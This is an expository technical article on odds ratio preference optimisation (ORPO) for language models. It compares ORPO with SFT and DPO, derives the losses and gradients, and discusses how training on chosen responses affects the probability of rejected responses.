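# ORPO and the role of rejected responses in preference training

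## Preference pairs and two ways to train on them

After pretraining on large amounts of text, a language model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers teach it to do so by training it further on examples. One common type of example is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses. A person or another model has judged one response (the chosen response) to be better than the other (the rejected response). Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), a method from 2024, trains a model to imitate the chosen response and penalises the rejected one at the same time.

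Lambert's (2026) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contains an example of such a pair. The prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with g. The chosen response begins "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and opens every line with a g. The rejected response begins "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and doesn't follow the rule. Lambert generated both with GPT-4.5, asking for the poem once with the rule and once without, then paired both poems with the prompt that included the rule.

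The rejected poem is a decent answer in most respects. It is on topic, it is about as long as the chosen poem, and both poems even rhyme "roam" with "home". A model that imitates the chosen poem learns all its features together (the subject, the metre, the imagery, the initial g), and nothing in that single example shows that the g is the feature that matters. The rejected poem helps show this because it shares most of the other features. However, a dataset with thousands of such prompts would contain thousands of chosen responses that each obey a different rule, and a model could perhaps learn to follow the rule in a prompt from those alone. How much a model loses without the rejected responses depends on what training does to the probabilities of both responses, and describing that requires some notation.

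### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these numbers:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $m$ tokens, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the set of model parameters. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

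Every factor is at most 1, so longer responses tend to have lower probabilities whatever their quality. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short response the probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5. Their product is 0.08. An eight-token response with the same four probabilities twice over has a product of 0.0064, although the model finds each of its tokens just as predictable. Dividing the summed log-probability by the number of tokens removes this effect:

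$$\log P_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Both responses have an average log-probability of about −0.63, and its exponential, $P$, is about 0.53. $P$ is the length-normalised likelihood, which equals the geometric mean of the token probabilities. ORPO treats $P$ as a probability, but it differs from the chance that the model would write the whole response, which is 0.08 in the short example. Averaging also does not remove every influence of length, since a long response full of stock phrases can still have a higher $P$ than a short, surprising one.

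Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the plain form of imitation. It adjusts the parameters to minimise the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the tokens of a given response. On a preference pair, with $y_w$ for the chosen response, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

In the four-token example the loss is 0.63, and it would reach zero only if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. The loss normally excludes the prompt's tokens, as Lambert explains, so that the model learns to produce responses rather than predict users' questions. The rejected response, $y_l$, does not appear in the formula, so whether its probability falls, or rises along with that of the chosen response, depends on how the model generalises.

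### DPO and the reference model

The older way to use both responses was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers used the preference pairs to train a separate reward model to score responses, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same objective but uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

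The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model of choice. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward of a response, the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic (or sigmoid) function. RLHF seeks a model that earns a high reward but stays close to a frozen starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a factor $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The best model under that objective has a known form, in which $\pi(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Let $\Delta(y)$ stand for the gap between the two models' log-probabilities for a response:

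$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Solving for the reward then gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \, [\Delta(y) + \log Z(x)]$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of the other. What remains is a loss that contains only the two models' probabilities:

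$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \, \log \sigma \bigl( \beta \, [\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] \bigr)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over triples of prompt, chosen response and rejected response in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, whose parameters never change. Each $\Delta$ now uses $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi$, so it is the change in a response's log-probability since preference training began.

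At the start the two models are usually identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected response by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside the sigmoid becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the chosen response had *fallen* by 3 and that of the rejected response by 8, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.

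The reference model provides a baseline for each response, so that the loss does not penalize a response for being improbable at the start. It also keeps the RLHF constraint meant to stop the model from drifting too far from its starting point and from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. The reference model also affects the size of each update. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient gives more weight to pairs where the model, relative to the reference, currently ranks the rejected response above the preferred one. They found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

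Standard DPO sums token log-probabilities instead of averaging them, so a response's length can affect the size of its DPO score in a way that it cannot affect $P$. For example, if every token gains 0.01 in log-probability, a 300-token response gains 3 and a 30-token response gains 0.3.

### Two stages or one

Developers normally run SFT first and then start DPO from the resulting model, using a frozen copy of it as the reference. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this order partly because the responses in many preference datasets came from an SFT model. Where that model is not available, they make a substitute by running SFT on the chosen responses. The chosen responses are then used twice, first as text to imitate in SFT and then as the preferred responses in the DPO pairs.

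*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024), released as a preprint in March and published at the EMNLP conference that November, proposes merging the two stages. The method keeps the SFT loss on the chosen response and adds a weighted penalty, the odds-ratio loss, that favours the chosen response over the rejected one. It needs neither a preceding SFT stage nor a reference model.

ORPO needs less computation than DPO because it has no reference model. DPO has to run both responses through both models, which Hong and colleagues count as four forward passes per batch, against two for ORPO. ORPO also saves memory, though a developer using DPO can recover much of that saving by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once, storing them and removing the model from memory. ORPO's loss doesn't measure distance from an earlier model, so the only restraint on the model is the SFT term, which keeps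 pulling it towards the chosen responses.

Both ORPO and DPO use the rejected response, so comparing them cannot by itself show what that response contributes. That requires comparing training with and without it. Comparisons between the two methods also tend to vary several things at once. Zephyr, a DPO-trained model used as a baseline in the ORPO paper, went through SFT on about 200,000 conversations from a different dataset before training on preference pairs. A gap in scores between such a model and an ORPO model could come from the extra data, the separate SFT stage, the reference model or the form of the penalty.

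Even a two-stage recipe is short by current standards. According to Lambert, the open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Several later recipes train specialist models and distil them into one. Lambert considers the choice among DPO-like algorithms far less important than the starting model and the data.

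### The data and the tests

Two preference datasets recur in research on ORPO. The first, HH-RLHF, comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It consists of conversations in which crowdworkers compared two model responses at each step, picking the more helpful one in ordinary tasks and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The second, UltraFeedback, comes from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It has 63,967 instructions, each with four responses from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored the responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make a preference pair, developers commonly use the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one.

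In both datasets, the chosen response is only better than the rejected one and may still be bad. The less harmful of two responses to a hostile prompt may still be harmful, and Bai and colleagues warn that their harmlessness data is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. UltraFeedback's pool of models ranges from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, so the best response from four randomly drawn models can be mediocre. This matters for imitation, which copies the chosen response whatever its quality, whereas a contrast uses only the information that one response was preferred to the other.

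The usual tests of the trained models rely on a language model as the judge:

- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo estimates how often the tested model's answer beats one from a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo.
- Its length-controlled version, from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fits a regression to the judge's preferences and estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.
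- MT-Bench, from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and GPT-4 typically marks each answer out of ten.
- Arena-Hard, from Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, has 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, and the judge compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4.

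Language models are useful judges but have known biases. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. But when they padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the answers' own lists, two weaker judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. Length also strongly affected the original AlpacaEval score. When Dubois and colleagues told one model to be either concise or detailed, its win rate went from 22.9% to 64.3%. With length control, the range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Preference training often makes answers longer, so the uncontrolled score is weak evidence that it improved their content.

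The tests also differ in how well they distinguish models. Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models of early 2024 and counted the pairs whose confidence intervals did not overlap. These made up 87.4% of pairs on their own Arena-Hard, 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and only 22.6% on MT-Bench, so a lead of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench probably means very little. And when developers train on UltraFeedback and then test with a GPT-4 judge, models from the same family both label the training data and score the test, so a model can gain points by matching GPT-4's preferences, whether or not people share them.

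## Why imitating chosen responses may not lower rejected ones

SFT on chosen responses often raises the probability of rejected ones too, at least early in training. The rise comes mainly from the parameters that the two responses share, and it may not last if training continues. Hong and colleagues, who saw both probabilities rise in a pilot run with a 350-million-parameter model, attribute it to a gap in the loss. They argue that cross-entropy has a term for each token of the chosen response but none that penalises the model for giving the rejected response a high probability, and they designed ORPO to fill that gap. The missing term is a poor explanation, however, because cross-entropy already lowers the probability of competing tokens at every position where it applies.

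### What cross-entropy does to the other tokens

At a single position in the chosen response, the loss is

$$\ell = -\sum_{i=1}^{|V|} y_i \log p_i$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The zeros remove all terms but one, so the loss is $-\log p_k$, where $k$ is the correct token. Hong and colleagues therefore write that cross-entropy does not directly penalize the logits of the other tokens.

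A logit, $z_i$, is the raw score that the model computes for a token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Substituting this into the loss gives $\ell = -z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which contains the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

as Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, also derive. Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient. The logit of the correct token therefore rises in proportion to $1 - p_k$, and the logit of every other token falls in proportion to that token's own probability. So there is a penalty after all, and it is largest for the strongest competitor.

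The two goldfish poems show this at their first word. The chosen poem opens with "Golden" and the rejected one with "In". Suppose that the model considers only four opening words, and that one step of size 0.5 acts directly on their logits:

| Opening word | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden (chosen) | 0.200 | −0.8 | 0.305 |
| In (rejected) | 0.400 | 0.4 | 0.334 |
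| The | 0.300 | 0.3 | 0.264 |
| Swimming | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0.097 |

"In" loses the most, even though the training example does not contain the rejected poem.

A lower logit doesn't always mean a lower probability. If one wrong token dominates, its probability can fall so much that rare tokens become more likely. For example, suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.05, a dominant wrong token has 0.90 and a third token has 0.05. A step of size 1 then raises the third token's probability to about 0.09, although its logit has fallen slightly. This exception could matter when the rejected response opens with a word that already has a low probability. In other cases, SFT directly lowers the rejected token's probability at the point where the two responses diverge.

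The direct effect stops after that point. SFT trains the model to predict "swimmer" after the prompt and "Golden", then "circling" after "Golden swimmer". In the rejected poem, "circles" follows the prompt and "In", a context that never occurs in the chosen poem. Cross-entropy therefore doesn't directly change the probability of the rest of the rejected poem given "In". If both responses had begun with the same phrase, such as "Here is a short poem", SFT would even have directly raised the probability of those shared tokens in both.

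Small gains in the log-probabilities of the remaining tokens can outweigh the loss at the first one. In the table, the log-probability of "In" falls by 0.18. If the rejected response has nine more tokens and each gains 0.05 for some other reason, the total rises by 0.27. The response is then about 31% more probable, even though the model is less likely to begin it. Real responses often have hundreds of tokens after the point of divergence, so these later tokens usually affect the total more than the one token that SFT lowers directly.

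It is less clear that such a rise is harmful. The tail of a rejected response only matters if the model generates the start of that response, and the model may predict the tail better just because it has become better at writing poems, or at writing in the style of an assistant. Hong and colleagues partly accept this, since they read the joint rise as a sign that cross-entropy moves the model towards the right domain, in their case dialogue. They object that cross-entropy does not also separate the good answers in that domain from the bad ones.

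### How learning one response raises another

The reason the tail can gain is that a language model has no separate parameters for each response. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ with respect to the parameters, and $g_l$ the same gradient for the rejected response. One small SFT step on the chosen response adds $\eta g_w$ to the parameters, where $\eta$ is the step size. (Dividing the loss by the length of the response would only rescale $\eta$.) To first order, the two log-probabilities change by

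$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx \eta \, \lVert g_w \rVert^2, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx \eta \, \langle g_w, g_l \rangle$$

The squared length of $g_w$ can't be negative, so the chosen response becomes more probable. The change in the rejected response's probability depends on the inner product of the two gradients, which we get by multiplying them parameter by parameter and adding the results. The inner product is positive when the parameter changes that make the chosen response more probable also tend to make the rejected one more probable.

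This is a reasonable expectation for a preference pair because the two responses answer the same prompt in the same language, usually in a similar format and with many of the same words. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, prove for simplified models that the inner product grows as the responses share more tokens. They also show that the total inner product can be large and positive while the inner products at individual tokens are small and negative. This matches the goldfish example, where SFT lowers the probability of the rejected poem's first word and may raise the probability of most of the others.

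An SFT step on the chosen response can even raise the rejected response's log-probability more than the chosen one's. Suppose $\lVert g_w \rVert^2 = 4$, $\lVert g_l \rVert^2 = 9$ and $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle = 5$. The step then raises the chosen log-probability by $4\eta$ and the rejected one by $5\eta$. This requires the rejected response to have the longer gradient, which Yuan and colleagues report is often the case.

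Ren and Sutherland break the same effect into three factors. If the model trains on an example $(x_u, y_u)$, its log-probabilities for another input $x_o$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \, A(x_o) \, K(x_o, x_u) \, G(x_u, y_u)$$

The gradient $G = p - y$ from above sets the direction and size of the update and shrinks as the model learns the example. The matrix $K$ measures how similarly the logits for the two inputs depend on the model's parameters. $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, taking the softmax normalisation into account. For text, the input at each position is the prompt plus the preceding tokens, and the total effect is a sum over the tokens of the training response.

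They illustrate $K$ with a classifier of handwritten digits. Training it on a picture of a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for pictures of 9s, because the network represents the two digits similarly. The same update has little effect on dissimilar pictures. On this account, a rejected response is similar enough to the chosen one that training on the chosen response can also raise the rejected one's probability.

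They then ran SFT on the chosen responses from 5,000 preference pairs in either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, using six language models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the training prompts, they recorded the log-probabilities of many different responses every 25 updates. The log-probability of the chosen response rose throughout. The log-probability of the rejected response rose slightly at first and then fell, as did those of ChatGPT's rewordings of the chosen response and even of an unrelated English sentence. The log-probability of a random shuffle of the chosen response's words fell from the start.

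Their explanation is that two pressures compete. Overlap raises the probability of responses that resemble the chosen one, while normalisation lowers the probability of all others. Early in training $G$ is large, so the upward pressure outweighs the downward one for any response that looks like ordinary text. As the model learns the chosen responses, $G$ shrinks and the downward pressure dominates. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, describes these pressures as a local pull and a global push. The shuffled text is a useful control because it has the same words as the chosen response but is not grammatical. It should therefore benefit little from the pull, and its probability falls steadily, as the explanation predicts.

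Ren and Sutherland attribute the downward pressure to the fact that the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, but this part of the explanation needs qualifying. In their runs, the average log-probability of the chosen response rose from about −130 to about −90 over eight epochs (passes through the data). A log-probability of −90 is a probability of roughly $10^{-39}$, so this increase lowered the total probability of the other responses by almost nothing. The pressure more plausibly arises token by token, where raising the probability of one token can greatly reduce the probabilities of the alternatives, and then spreads through the shared parameters to similar contexts.

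Another comparison supports the role of similarity. When Ren and Sutherland trained a model on chosen responses, the probability of rewordings of those responses fell more slowly than that of the model's original answer to the same prompt. Rewordings of the rejected responses did not have this advantage. When they trained on the rejected responses instead, only rewordings of the rejected responses had it. The differences were small, but they depended on which responses were used for training, which a general effect of fine-tuning would not explain.

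Training on one response can make another more probable even if a judge would rate the two differently. In the same experiments, training on one piece of text written by ChatGPT raised the probability of other text by ChatGPT, largely regardless of its meaning. Rewordings that kept a response's format but changed its meaning also tended to be more probable than ones that kept the meaning but changed the format. If SFT mostly teaches format, it should raise the probability of a rejected response in the same format almost as much as that of a chosen one. This is a particular concern for datasets such as UltraFeedback, where language models wrote both responses.

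The early rise does not appear in every experiment. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on programming tasks, using 2,500 training examples and three code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They report that SFT raised the probability of the chosen programs and lowered that of the other programs they tracked. They recorded probabilities only every 100 updates, so they could have missed a brief rise at the start. Alternatively, wrong programs may differ from right ones in ways the models learn quickly during SFT.

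The evidence for the general account is fairly good but has two limitations. All of these models are small by current standards, and the account assumes that the pattern of which examples influence which others stays roughly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland could check this assumption directly for the digit classifier, but calculating $K$ for a language model took too much compute, so they used an indirect lower bound instead.

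### What SFT and DPO allow at their optimum

If the probability of the chosen response keeps rising, the probability of the rejected one must eventually approach zero. Yin and colleagues show this with a model that has three possible responses to a prompt, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The dataset contains a single pair, in which $y_1$ is chosen and $y_2$ is rejected, and nobody has rated $y_3$.

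| | $y_1$ (chosen) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (unrated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| SFT optimum | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One DPO optimum | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Here the SFT loss is zero only when $y_1$ has all the probability. A model with enough capacity, trained for long enough, would therefore never write the rejected response to this prompt, even without an explicit penalty.

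Cross-entropy can remove rejected responses to the training prompts if training gets close enough to the optimum, so the ORPO argument has to be about training that stops well before then and about prompts outside the training data. Both conditions are normal in practice. Hong and colleagues trained their SFT baselines for a single epoch, and developers want good answers to new prompts, where memorising the old answers is of little use. On a new prompt, what the model writes depends on which features of the chosen responses it has generalised, and a rejected response shares many of them.

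The DPO row shows a different problem. With these reference probabilities, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{0.3 \, \pi(y_2)}{0.2 \, \pi(y_1)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The DPO loss reaches zero whenever $\pi(y_2)$ is zero and $\pi(y_1)$ is not. A model that assigns 0.2 to the chosen response $y_1$, 0.0 to the rejected response $y_2$ and 0.8 to a response that nobody rated therefore has zero loss, even though $y_1$ has become less likely than it was at the start. The reference model does not prevent this, because the loss compares the two models only on $y_1$ and $y_2$.

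Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, used an earlier version of this example to compare DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They prove that every solution PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find some of the solutions that do so. During PPO training, the model generates responses, including some outside the preference data, and the RLHF penalty for moving away from the reference model applies to them. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such responses low.

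The mathematical survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) concludes from the example that developers should not use DPO when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly. The example alone does not support such a firm rule, because it shows that a bad solution exists but not that training finds it. If each of the three responses had its own logit, the DPO gradient would raise the logit of $y_1$, lower the logit of $y_2$ by the same amount and leave the logit of $y_3$ unchanged. Once the first two logits had each moved by 3, the probabilities would be about 0.92, 0.002 and 0.08, so DPO would be approaching the same solution as SFT.

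For the unrated response to gain, something else has to move it, and in a language model the shared parameters can do that. Yuan and colleagues derive the first-order changes under DPO:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C \left( \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle \right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C \left( \langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \lVert g_l \rVert^2 \right)$$

$C$ is a positive factor that includes the step size. With the same numbers as before (4, 9 and 5), the chosen log-probability changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$. The gap between them widens, as intended, but both responses become less likely. The same overlap that raises the rejected response's probability under SFT lowers the chosen response's probability under DPO. The lost probability must go to other responses.

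Where the lost probability goes depends partly on the softmax. Ren and Sutherland show that pushing down an already unlikely token moves probability towards the token that was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, reversing the SFT gradient for the third token with a step of size 1 changes them to about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The top token gains more than the penalised token loses because the middle one also falls. After the two responses in a pair diverge, training pushes down the rejected response's tokens without pushing up a chosen token in the same contexts, so the token that gains probability may be one that no judge has preferred.

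A contrastive loss therefore needs an anchor, a term that determines where the probability should go. PPO's anchor is its penalty for leaving the reference model, and ORPO's is the SFT loss on the chosen response. In the three-response example, the model with probabilities of 0.2, 0.0 and 0.8 has an SFT loss of 1.61, so only putting all the probability on $y_1$ brings the sum of the two losses to zero. In the gradient example, an SFT step plus a contrast with twice its weight would change the chosen log-probability by $4 - 2 = +2$ and the rejected one by $5 - 8 = -3$, in units of the step size. With a weight below 1.25 the rejected response would still rise, and with a weight above 4 the chosen one would fall. ORPO scales the two gradients differently, but setting $\lambda$ involves the same trade-off.

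An SFT anchor ties the model to the chosen responses even where better ones exist. Yin and colleagues argue that, in code, there is little reason to move probability away from a program that passes all its tests, but the faster of two programs may still be slow, and a model that moves away from it could find a better one. They propose a loss that weights DPO by $P$, the length-normalised likelihood of the response, and SFT by $1 - P$, so that imitation dominates until the model has learned the chosen responses. They report that this matched or beat SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO on six coding tasks. Whether moving away from the chosen program helps depends on what the model already favours, since the squeezing effect would move probability to a slow program as readily as to a fast one.

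### The unlikelihood penalty

The idea of adding an explicit penalty to cross-entropy is older than DPO. Hong and colleagues take it from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019), which aimed to stop language models from repeating themselves. One model in the paper, trained on Wikipedia articles, kept repeating "We're going to crash" when continuing a passage about a failing aircraft. When the model always picked the most probable next word, 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text.

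This is an example of cross-entropy failing to remove something the training data hardly contain. Human writers rarely get stuck in loops, so the softmax had lowered the probability of wrong repetitions wherever they competed with the correct next word. But once a model has written the same sentence twice, it is in a context its training text almost never includes, much like a model that has opened its poem with "In".

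Welleck and colleagues added a second term to the loss at each position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \log (1 - p_c)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of unwanted tokens, and $p_c$ is the model's probability for one of them. In the basic version, the set contains every token already in the passage except the correct next one. The term is close to zero when an unwanted token has a probability of 0.01, but it is 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.3 at 0.9.

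The gradient of $-\log(1 - p_c)$ with respect to the token's own logit is $p_c$. Cross-entropy already pushes a wrong token down by $p_c$, so adding this penalty with a weight of 1 doubles the push. The penalty's push also fades as the token becomes unlikely. Reversing the SFT gradient instead gives a push of $1 - p_c$, which is strongest for tokens that are already unlikely. In the squeezing example, that push was 0.95 for a token with a probability of 0.05, whereas the unlikelihood penalty's push would have been 0.05.

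The basic penalty reduced the share of duplicates from 44% to 28%, but it applied only in contexts from the training text. Welleck and colleagues therefore also tried a version that penalises repeated phrases in the model's own continuations. Fine-tuning an ordinary model this way for 1,500 updates cut duplicates to 14%, and using both versions cut them to 6%. The combined model predicted held-out text slightly worse than the original (a perplexity of 26.7 against 25.6, where lower is better), but crowdworkers preferred its continuations 82% of the time. The larger gain from the second version suggests that the contexts in which a penalty applies matter, as well as the tokens it covers.

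Repetition is easy to penalise because a program can find the repeated words. No similar list of words exists for an answer that is evasive or subtly wrong, so ORPO uses the rejected response instead. Hong and colleagues present this as a way to penalise faults that vary by prompt without compiling sets of bad tokens. The term $1 - p$ also appears in ORPO, but for the whole response, since the log odds of a response are $\log P - \log(1 - P)$. Because of the extra $\log P$, ORPO's penalty does not fade in quite the same way as the original penalty.

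The rejected response also supplies the contexts that SFT lacks. Because ORPO computes $P$ for the full rejected poem, its penalty applies to "circles" after "In" and to every later word. But most of those words are harmless, such as "goldfish" in a poem about a goldfish, which a hand-made list would not have included. The loss partly offsets this by also raising the probability of the chosen response, which shares many features with the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues suggest masking out most tokens so that the contrast acts only on the few that distinguish the responses.

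ORPO's penalty also differs from the more successful version of unlikelihood training, in which Welleck and colleagues penalised text their model had just written. ORPO penalises the rejected responses in a fixed preference dataset, which other models usually wrote, so the penalty may fall on mistakes that the model in training would rarely make.

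## The odds-ratio loss step by step

ORPO's loss is the SFT loss on the chosen response plus a penalty that shrinks as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. At the weights Hong and colleagues used for their main models, the penalty has a fairly small direct effect. For a pair with ordinary likelihoods, it pushes the rejected response down only 4% to 8% as strongly as the whole loss pushes the chosen one up. Whether this is enough to make the rejected response less likely depends on how much training on the chosen response also makes the rejected one more likely.

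### From likelihood to loss

The calculation starts from $P$, the length-normalised likelihood. Suppose that the average log-probability per token is −1.0 for the chosen response and −1.6 for the rejected one. Both values lie within the range that Hong and colleagues recorded during training, roughly −2.5 to −0.9. The next quantity is the odds:

$$\text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

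Odds are close to $P$ when $P$ is small and grow much faster than $P$ near 1. A $P$ of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 0.11, a $P$ of 0.5 to odds of 1 and a $P$ of 0.9 to odds of 9. For the example pair, the values are:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| $P$ | 0.368 | 0.202 |
| $1 - P$ | 0.632 | 0.798 |
| Odds | 0.582 | 0.253 |

Dividing one response's odds by the other's gives an odds ratio of 2.30, whose logarithm is 0.833. The odds-ratio loss passes this logarithm through the same log-sigmoid function that DPO uses:

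$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma \left( \log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The loss for this pair is 0.361. It would be $\log 2$, or 0.693, if both responses had the same likelihood, and 1.194 if the two likelihoods were swapped. In Bradley-Terry terms, ORPO uses the log odds of a response as its reward, while DPO measures its reward against the reference model.

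The full loss adds the two parts, with $\lambda$ as the weight of the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$$

The SFT loss is 1.0 here, so the total is 1.036 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1.361 at $\lambda = 1$. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for Mistral-7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 (7B) and 0.25 for Phi-2 (2.7B).

The ORPO paper says that odds of $k$ mean the model is $k$ times more likely to generate the response than not to generate it. That would be true if $P$ were the probability of the response, but $P$ is length-normalised, and its values for different responses do not sum to one. For example, if a model chose each token by tossing a fair coin, all eight possible three-token responses would have a $P$ of 0.5, for a total of 4. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) also note, in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment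 Algorithms are a Blur*, that a length-normalised likelihood is no longer strictly a probability. The loss still works for scoring responses, but its odds do not have their usual meaning.

### The gradient

Let $z$ be the log odds ratio. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, which equals $-1/(1 + e^z)$. Since $e^z$ is the odds ratio itself, the size of the derivative is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{1 + \text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x) / \text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

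The gradient of $z$ requires the gradient of one response's log odds, $\log P - \log(1 - P)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $\log(1 - P)$ is $-\frac{P}{1 - P} \nabla_\theta \log P$. Subtracting it from $\nabla_\theta \log P$ leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \log \text{odds} = \left(1 + \frac{P}{1 - P}\right) \nabla_\theta \log P = \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P}{1 - P}$$

The gradient of the odds-ratio loss is therefore

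$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\delta \, h, \qquad h = \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters along $+\delta h$, which raises the chosen response's log odds relative to the rejected one's. The factor $\delta$ is 0.5 when the odds are equal, approaches 1 when the rejected response has much higher odds, and approaches 0 when the chosen response does. It is 0.303 for the example pair. The penalty therefore concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or gives nearly equal odds.

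In the ORPO paper, Hong and colleagues write the gradient as $\delta h$, without the minus sign, because their appendix differentiates $\log \sigma$ instead of $-\log \sigma$. Gradient descent using that expression as written would make the rejected response more likely. The error is harmless in practice because the loss has the right sign and training software differentiates it automatically.

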